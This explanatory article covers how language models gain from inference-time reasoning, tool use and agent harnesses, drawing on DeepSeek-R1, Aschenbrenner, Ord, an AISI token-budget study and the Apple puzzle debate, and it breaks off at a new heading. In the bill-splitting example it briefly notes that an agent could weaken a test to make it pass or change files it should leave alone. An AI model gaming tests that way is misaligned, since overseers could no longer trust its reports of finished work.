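# Will AI keep gaining from inference-time reasoning and tool use?

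## What is claimed about constrained AI systems, and what do the terms mean?

Large language models are the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Until about 2024, developers improved them mainly by training larger models on more text. Since then, much of the progress has come from letting models reason at length before answering, connecting them to tools such as web search and code execution, and running them as agents that carry out many steps on their own. Some researchers think that current systems are still heavily constrained, and that removing these constraints will bring further large gains. Others think that developers have already made the easiest gains, and that cost and unreliability will slow further progress.

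### How a language model reasons

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To produce a token, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Researchers call the computation used to run a trained model inference-time compute, or test-time compute. They usually count it in tokens, because each new token takes roughly one more pass through the model.

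A model learns to predict the next word during pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who has written extensively on this dispute, described the process in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The model is given four words and predicts the fifth, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right word would have been slightly more likely. After many repetitions, the result is a "base model". Later stages, together called post-training, make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

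A model that answers immediately is at a disadvantage on hard problems, because it has to commit to the start of an answer before it has worked anything out. With a chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do a long calculation in small pieces. At first, users got this effect through prompting, with phrases as simple as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

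OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, an earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, a US exam for top high school mathematics students, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each problem. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI gave few details, but four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI published a much fuller account of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

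DeepSeek used tasks that a program can mark. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for competitive programming it ran the model's code against a set of tests. A second reward, with the same weight, went to the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing in the scheme graded the reasoning itself. For every question the model produced 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward *r* with those of its group to get a quantity called the advantage:

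$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason to suspect that RL partly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

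In 10,400 training steps, the version that DeepSeek trained by RL alone improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same AIME exam. Its answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and they began to include checks and fresh attempts. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in the run, length and accuracy both jumped. But the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions, which the training had not covered. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a common part of training.

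### Tools, harnesses and agents

A model by itself only produces text, however long its chain of thought. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a short request in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command that runs a program's tests. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

The software outside the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools, runs the model in a loop, and manages the context, which is the text the model can take into account at once. An agent is a model in a harness that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. A long run can fill the available context, so some harnesses replace the earlier parts with a summary and continue. Developers call this context compaction.

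A small programming job shows what each addition does. Suppose an app splits restaurant bills, and a customer complains that three people sharing £10 pay £3.33 each, leaving a penny unpaid. The developer pastes the relevant function into a chat window and asks for a fix that keeps any two people's shares within a penny of each other.

A plain model starts writing code at once. One likely answer is to charge the first person any pennies left over after an even split. This works for three people sharing £10, but when six people share £20, two pennies are left over, and the first person pays £3.35 while everyone else pays £3.33. The model chose its approach in the first few tokens and never tried a second case.

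A reasoning model might well begin with the same idea. In its chain of thought, it tries several bills and finds that the shares differ by two pence on the one with six people. It changes the rule so that the leftover pennies go to different people before writing its answer. The function is now correct, but the model has not run it and has no access to the rest of the app, where the code that prints receipts still uses the old rounding.

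An agent gets the same request along with the whole project. It searches for other places that split bills, finds the receipt code, edits both files and runs the tests. One test fails because of a mistyped name. The agent receives the error message as text, corrects the line and stops when the tests pass. The plain model might have used a hundred tokens on this job, the reasoning model a few thousand and the agent tens of thousands, many of them file contents and test output it had to read. The agent also had more ways to do damage, such as changing a file it should have left alone or weakening a test to make it pass.

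### Aschenbrenner's case for "unhobbling"

In June 2024, three months before the reasoning models came out, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known argument that systems like these have a lot of unused ability. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

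Aschenbrenner reached this by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, separately for different sources of progress. One was the physical computation used in training, which he estimated grew by about half an order of magnitude each year. Another was algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods that produce an equally good base model from less computation, which he estimated added about as much again. He combined the two into "effective compute" and expected it to grow roughly 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4.

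Unhobbling was his word for removing constraints that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He treated it as separate from both because it leaves the base model unchanged, and it often costs only a fraction of what pretraining does. He called it the hardest of his categories to quantify and left it out of his main graph, but he thought past gains from it were roughly as large as those from the other sources. His evidence included GPT-4's results on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering problems. The model solved about 2% alone and 14 to 23% inside an agent harness called Devin. He also cited results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On its agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and harnesses raised the score to nearly 40%.

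Aschenbrenner then listed what still held models back in mid-2024. They had no long-term memory. They could not use a computer in the way a person does, and mostly could not go away and work on a problem for a day or a week. They wrote their answers straight off, without thinking first, and they knew next to nothing about the user's company or job. (Developers have since loosened all of these constraints to some degree.)

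He expected the most from what he called the "test-time compute overhang". If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens would correspond to months. He based a rough estimate of the possible gain on a 2021 result by Andy Jones on the board game Hex, where about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could make up for one order of magnitude less in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking could have the same effect as about 1,000 times more pretraining, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought that achieving this might take only modest changes, perhaps "a small amount of RL" to teach a model to plan and to correct its own errors.

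This last guess looks good in hindsight, since it comes close to describing o1. The numbers are weaker, because Hex is a small game with a clear winner, and language models might not trade training for thinking at a similar rate. The comparison between tokens and working time also holds only if the millionth token is about as useful as the hundredth. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that models at the time went "off the rails" or got stuck well before that point. He also cautioned that developers might run out of training text, that unhobbling might stop at "expert chatbots", and that the stock of unhobblings was "likely finite".

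### The claim that the cheap gains are gone

People who hold the opposing view accept that the gains were real but ask how much compute they required. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an article by Ord, recounts that developers scaled up pretraining by a factor of about a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They used very little compute on RL for reasoning by comparison, and models used few tokens on each answer, so both were easy to scale up from such a low starting point.

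Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives the most developed version of the argument. Each tenfold increase in compute raises performance by roughly the same amount. When RL costs about 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL spending adds less than a tenth to the total training bill. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase makes the bill 5.5 times larger. A company can move from a tiny RL budget to a large one only once. In November 2025, Ord thought leading developers were close to spending as much on RL as on pretraining, with perhaps another jump or two still to come.

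Inference spending started low as well, and it has the further drawback that it recurs with every task, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared pretraining to an employee's education and inference to the hours the employee spends on an assignment. Spending 1,000 minutes on a report instead of 10 may improve it a great deal, but going from 1,000 to 100,000 would take most of a working year, and few reports are worth that. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers the possibility that the first AI systems to match people at a job will for a time cost more than the people.

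This argument is about compute and doesn't rule out progress from better learning methods. It overlaps with Aschenbrenner's position, since he too wrote that the 2020s were "reaping one-time gains". In the interview, Ord instead criticized Aschenbrenner's essay for counting on the returns to pretraining holding up, when they seem to have weakened soon after GPT-4. That makes the effective-compute part of Aschenbrenner's forecast less credible but has little effect on the part about unhobbling.

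The two sides disagree about how many gains of this kind remain, and whether new ones will appear as old ones run out. *Trust me bro just one more RL scale up*, a post that predicts neither a surge nor a stall, treats each striking advance as part of what keeps a fairly steady trend going. If that is right, we learn little about the trend by showing that one particular gain cannot be repeated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raises a different objection in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, its reply to Ord. It agrees with much of his analysis but points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little public data on how RL scales.

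### What would it mean for the gains to continue?

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether the best achievable performance keeps rising, regardless of cost. That can differ greatly from performance under ordinary limits. OpenAI tested a model developed from o1 on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It reported that the model scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. Test designers also have to choose a limit. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the compute limit for agents changes their measured capability, and even how fast the frontier seems to move.

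A bigger budget helps only if the model can use it. James Tillman uses the term compute extrapolation for gains that continue when a model spends more compute on a task than it did on almost any task in training. The evidence is mixed. *E3*, a paper on training models to explore, found that most existing reasoning models did not extrapolate well beyond their training budgets. *Reasoning Cache* presents a method in which the model summarises its work as it goes, and reports that this extends reasoning to ten times the length seen in training.

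Another question is whether performance at a fixed cost keeps rising. Larger tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring cost as a share of what a person would charge. Say a person costs $50 an hour. A model that spends $2 on a one-hour task and a successor that spends $16 on an eight-hour task both come to 4% of the human cost, so cost alone would not prevent another such step. If the successor instead spends $20 on the one-hour task to succeed more often, the share rises from 4% to 40%, which leaves little room for another such increase. The post reserves the term inference scaling for this second pattern, though most writers apply it to any gain from spending more inference-time compute on each task. The post suggests that most progress in 2025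 probably did not depend on a rising share of human cost, but this is a judgement, and the post's graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea.

A final question is whether systems do real work dependably. The olympiad result needed a judge that could tell a correct program from 9,999 others. Most offices have no such judge, and a person who has to check every result may save little time. Ord notes that extra inference helps most where a solution is objectively verifiable. A model could therefore keep improving on contests and get cheaper while remaining hard to trust with a company's accounts.

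Two measures come up repeatedly in this debate. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* explains that METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish in minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter and closer to what an employer would want to know, although one failure in five is still a lot for most jobs.

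The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for each model, combined from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Individual benchmarks stop being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and combining them makes it possible to compare models from different years. The ECI measures capability broadly, but it does not account for the resources a model used to get its scores, and it can cover only the kinds of work that people have turned into tests.

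## How does more computation at run time improve answers, and where do the gains stop?

A model can use extra inference-time compute on a task in two basic ways. In serial scaling, it makes one long attempt, in which it reasons, checks its work and revises it. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a person or a program picks one of the results. Most real systems combine the two methods, which improve answers for different reasons and have different limits.

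### One long attempt

A model can learn from its failures during a long attempt, as the reasoning model did with the bill-splitting function, because it can still read its earlier text. If the model is also told when a submitted answer is wrong and can submit another, it can keep making progress for a long time.

Early mistakes carry over into later steps. If a model misreads the question and never corrects the error, more computation only extends the reasoning built on it. Long attempts are also slow because the model has to generate its tokens in order.

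### Many separate attempts

Separate attempts can run at the same time, and an early mistake in one does no harm to the others. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on any single try, and that the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

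A model that solves a task only 5% of the time will solve it at least once in ten tries with a probability of about 40%, and in a hundred tries it almost certainly will. Benchmarks contain a mix of tasks, though. Take one where the model has a 5% chance on half of the tasks (*p* = 0.05) and a 0.05% chance on the other half (*p* = 0.0005):

| Tries per task | Easier half solved | Harder half solved | All tasks solved |
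|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39% | 70% |

Each row allows ten times as many tries as the one above it. Going from 100 to 1,000 tries per task raises the score by 18 percentage points. Almost all of that gain comes from the harder half of the tasks, because the model already solves nearly all of the easier ones within 100 tries. With 10,000 tries, it would solve the harder half too, but only because this invented benchmark contains nothing more difficult.

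Real benchmarks usually have tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some that the model will practically never solve. A task that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt takes roughly 1/*p* attempts. If the difficulties are spread evenly across powers of ten, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved tasks. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). According to the online guide *Test-Time Compute Scaling*, their coverage, meaning the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, over a 10,000-fold range.

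### Why parallel attempts need a checker

High coverage means that there is a right answer among the samples, but someone still has to find it. Finding it is easy for a program with a good set of tests. It's also easy in a contest that accepts thousands of submissions and counts the best, which is how OpenAI's olympiad model got its highest score.

Without a check like that, one option is a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. This works if the right answer comes up more often than any other. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time, and it's hard to apply to essays or business plans, where no two answers are the same.

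An imperfect checker can also make the extra attempts nearly useless. On the harder tasks in the example, 1,000 attempts produce an average of 0.5 correct answers. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About ten wrong answers then pass, so only about one in twenty accepted answers is correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change that proportion.

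Some early work tried to build better checkers and spend compute more selectively. Snell and colleagues (2024) studied search guided by a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution as well as its result, and a method that adapts the model's answers to each prompt. When they chose the strategy based on the question's difficulty, a model could match or beat one 14 times larger, according to *Test-Time Compute Scaling*.

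More recent work suggests that the simple methods waste a lot of tokens. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes AutoTTS, a project in which a coding agent wrote the rules for when to start, continue or abandon an attempt. On mathematics benchmarks, the resulting program was as accurate as a majority vote among 64 answers and used about 70% fewer tokens.

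### How far can thinking replace training?

Aschenbrenner based his guess about how much inference compute can replace training compute on the board game Hex, where cutting training compute tenfold takes about 16 times as much inference compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that the same cut for a language model would take about 25 times as much (1.4 orders of magnitude), so his guess was fairly close.

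But MIRI also found that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, and larger models gained more from each token on harder and longer tasks. The exchange rate therefore holds only over a limited range, and a weak model can't reach every score by using more tokens.

AI agents' performance seems to level off sooner than humans' as spending rises. METR (2026) typically draws the two curves this way in a discussion of how to measure ability, and considers the picture accurate for most tasks today, although it could change.

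### What the AI Security Institute measured

The broadest measurements of these effects come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI. The study tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The models worked on five benchmarks:

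- TerminalBench 2.0, which consists of jobs done through a computer's command line (86 tasks).
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems (100 tasks).
- FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics (12 tasks).
- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, which has expert questions from many subjects (100 tasks). The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't guess their way through.
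- HealthBench Hard, in which another model grades medical answers against criteria that doctors wrote (100 tasks).

They also reused data from two of the institute's cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, short exercises in skills such as breaking into websites and cracking codes. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Ten models had attempted the short tasks and five had attempted the network attack, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

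The researchers deliberately kept the setup simple, running every model in the main experiment in the same basic harness. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, except in the cyber tests, which allowed 50 or 100 million. The harness compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if a separate model judged three answers in a row to be essentially the same.

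In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, it received what the researchers call oracle feedback, which showed after every submission whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave a partial score. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. An attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. This can overstate performance without feedback, because the model may have gone on to submit a wrong answer after a correct one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks.

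The table shows the average effect across models of raising each benchmark's token budget from its usual level to the study's limit. The last two columns compare using the full budget on one attempt with splitting it evenly across ten.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Solved with one long attempt | Solved with ten shorter attempts |
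|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks are the upper end of a range that the researchers estimated from limits on time or number of turns. HealthBench gives continuous scores, so in the comparison between one attempt and ten, a task counts as "solved" if its score is above the median.

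Extra compute raised scores more in mathematics than in software, but the budgets didn't grow by the same factor. FrontierMath's grew tenfold and HLE's almost eightyfold, while TerminalBench's grew by less than half. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gains are about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on HLE and 1 on SWE-Bench Pro. This conversion is rough, because the curves aren't straight lines and the gains differed a lot between models, but it suggests that TerminalBench gained little mainly because its usual budget was already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

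On HealthBench, by contrast, the score barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The researchers suggest that the questions may depend more on what a model knows than on how long it thinks, that the grading may be unable to detect further improvement, or that the harness may be a poor fit for the task.

### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at the end of the tested range. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short cyber tasks at 50 million. AISI reports that agents solved around 8% of those cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens.

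Three of the five models were still gaining on the simulated network attack when they reached the computation limit. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. The researchers think Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed a large share of the steps.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving with larger token budgets. On HLE, every model improved beyond the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six levelled off before 5 million. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

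Scores on the agent benchmarks keep rising partly because the benchmarks contain long tasks. On cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs increase with the time a skilled person would take, even counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. One task, The Last Ones, would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Each larger budget lets an agent finish more of the longer tasks, much as more attempts produce less likely successes. The number of tokens needed varies widely around this trend, which AISI has tested only in these two fields.

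A larger token budget can greatly increase measured ability. For the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The task length grew about sevenfold for twenty times the tokens, and whether anyone would run an agent this way in practice depends on the price of those tokens.

### More tries, with and without feedback

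Letting models submit more than one answer in an attempt helped on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on HLE. Feedback mattered most on HLE, where models gained 25 points from resubmitting when they learned whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. In ordinary use, there is rarely anyone who can tell a model whether its answer to an expert question is right, so the 9-point gain is more realistic. Even that may be too high, because it includes right answers that the model later replaced.

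On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, most unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, and models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting within three or four submissions. A larger token budget can't help much when a model has no new answers to try. On TerminalBench, however, more than a third of the unsuccessful attempts used up the whole budget, so some of them might have succeeded with more.

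Splitting the token budget across ten shorter attempts instead of spending it on one long attempt helped on average on every benchmark. It helped by far the most on HLE and HealthBench, whose questions a model can answer in relatively few tokens. On HealthBench, ten attempts beat one at a total budget of about 23,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only with a budget of at least 23 million, because an attempt that runs out of tokens halfway through a software problem earns no credit.

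However, the study counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, which assumes a perfect way of choosing among them. The gains from parallel attempts are largest on HLE and HealthBench, but they are also hardest to use there, because a model has to grade the answers using material that an ordinary user wouldn't have. On TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which come with tests that a program can run, the gain was only 3 to 6 points.

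Newer models also gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter attempts than with a single long one, though with only twelve problems this could partly be chance. The trend across benchmarks fits the idea that developers have made models better at long, continuous work.

### What newer models do with the extra compute

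To find out why newer models score higher at large budgets, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Efficiency is the number of tokens it needs for a task within its reach, and reliability is how often it succeeds on such a task.

Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On the short cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the improvement was mostly on harder problems. Reliability improved everywhere except HealthBench. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on four benchmarks but showed no clear change in efficiency on FrontierMath or HLE. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve, which makes it less likely that newer models look inefficient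 just because they take on harder work.

In AISI's study, later models gained more from large token budgets than earlier ones did, so progress in the models also raised the value of running them for longer. The argument that inference scaling is a one-time gain would hold if every model got the same benefit from extra tokens, because the gains would end once developers reached the largest budget anyone was willing to pay for. But the study also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

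The researchers describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They used one harness and avoided more elaborate methods, such as branching from a promising partial solution. The FrontierMath result is the least secure because it uses few problems and they are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. The newest model in the main experiment dates from March 2026, and more recent models may have differently shaped curves.

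### Can a model go beyond the compute it had in training?

The AISI curves show that scores often keep rising into the tens of millions of tokens, but they can't show whether the models were trained on attempts that long. If a model can make good use of only 100,000 tokens because that was the limit in training, its developer has to pay for longer training attempts before users can benefit from longer reasoning. If the model can make good use of many more tokens than it was trained with, users can get further gains from the same model by spending more.

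Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, gives an exact definition of this ability, compute extrapolation. A method shows it if performance keeps rising when the same method spends more than *N* compute on a task, where *N* is a threshold chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that each used no more than *N*. The definition doesn't use the longest training task as the threshold because a model would learn little from one unusual case.

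Tillman proposes two ways to describe how well this works. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops improving. The slope compares the gains beyond *N* with the gains one would expect from the curve below it. If *f* is a curve fitted to the results up to *N*, and *s*(*C*) is the actual performance at some larger amount of compute *C*, then the slope *m* is the number that satisfies

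$$s(C) = f(N) + m\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

For example, suppose *N* is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50% there, and its score has so far risen by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Extending that curve to 1 million tokens gives an expected score of 60%. A model that scores 55% has a slope of 0.5 because it gets half the expected gain, and one that stays at 50% has a slope of zero. If a model stops improving at 2 million tokens, its ceiling is 20 times *N*.

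Tillman considers the evidence "pretty good" that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 lacked this ability. The *E3* findings support this view, as does the jump in DeepSeek's accuracy after the company raised the maximum length. The DeepSeek result is only suggestive, because the company changed the length in training and testing at the same time.

Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress, than in work where small improvements are hard to recognise. He also believes the ceiling may often be extremely high, a thousand or even a million times *N*, or that there may be none, though this goes well beyond anything in the public measurements.

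Outsiders have no good way to test these claims on commercial models, because developers don't publish how much compute they used on each training task. If a model keeps improving up to 50 million tokens on a cyber task, it may be extrapolating far beyond its training, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that size. Context compaction, which regularly summarizes earlier work, makes this even harder to judge because each stretch of work can stay within the lengths used in training while the whole attempt goes far beyond them. The *Reasoning Cache* method works this way, and its results suggest that extrapolation is at least possible in a research setting where the training limits are known.

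### When longer thinking doesn't help

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, is the best-known evidence that extra thinking eventually stops helping. It compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, giving both the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the ordinary models did about as well if they could make several attempts and only the best one counted. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam. Reasoning may matter more on harder problems, but people found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, so the researchers suspected that older exam questions had leaked into the training data.

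To avoid this problem, they used four puzzles whose size they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

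The main comparison used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, all the models got almost no answers right.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models used more tokens to work through them, but close to the point where accuracy collapsed they began to use fewer, even though most of their token allowance was unused. This drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and less clear in Claude. Models given an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

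Other researchers quickly objected to the design of the experiment. The clearest error is that some of the larger versions of the river puzzle have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that with a boat for *k* people, *N* pairs can cross only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. The Apple researchers used a boat for three with the larger groups, so six or more pairs could never get across, and every model that tried received a zero. But the models also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which is solvable in 11 moves, so the impossible cases make the collapse look worse than it was but don't explain how it began.

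*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi results mostly measured whether a model would write out a very long list of moves. Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit allows 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit, and he thinks they chose to stop. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would end there to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

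This reply also has weaknesses. Lawsen ran too few trials for a strong statistical result, credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing, and had to correct errors in an earlier version. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a model may just remember the program. His experiment shows that the models knew the method, but they couldn't carry it out over hundreds of moves even when the Apple researchers supplied it.

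A small error rate can produce this kind of collapse even if the model's understanding of the puzzle doesn't change. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes the 5-disk puzzle 86% of the time, the 8-disk puzzle 28% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of accumulating errors, and argues that growth in solution length is one of three properties that limit how well sequence models learn a puzzle. Another is the number of possible moves, which may help explain why a short river crossing can be harder than a long Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues instead suggest that the models had seen few river puzzles of this kind because they are rare on the web.

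Whether the models made small errors, gave up early or lacked practice, they failed with tokens left, so none of these explanations implies that a larger budget would have helped. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how reasoning models in early 2025 used their budgets on long mechanical tasks. It is much weaker evidence of a permanent barrier, particularly since a model that can write and run a program doesn't need to list the moves by hand.

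It is unclear whether 2026 models would still fail these puzzles at similar sizes. The AISI results show that newer models can benefit from far more than 64,000 tokens on many other tasks, although those models had tools and could retry after failing.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Performance sometimes falls as compute rises, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, among the evidence that longer attempts can reduce performance.

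In the Apple experiment, a mild version of the problem appeared on easy puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often reached the right solution early in its chain of thought and then explored wrong ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, solutions that came later in its reasoning tended to be less accurate than earlier ones. With five to seven disks, continued reasoning helped slightly. The best length of reasoning therefore depends on the problem's difficulty, which a model has to estimate before solving it.

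The AISI study, which includes two models from 2026, found a similar problem. On HealthBench without feedback, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so their scores fell sharply when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. Scoring this way made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers once they found them. This is likely because a model can run code to see whether it works but has no comparable way to check a medical answer.

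## How much of the gain came from training, and can that training be scaled further?

Reasoning models score higher than the ordinary models they are built from, partly because RL has improved them and partly because they write far more tokens. Unlike the training, the tokens add a cost to every task, so how much of the gain comes from each affects how expensive further progress will be.

### Training or longer thinking?

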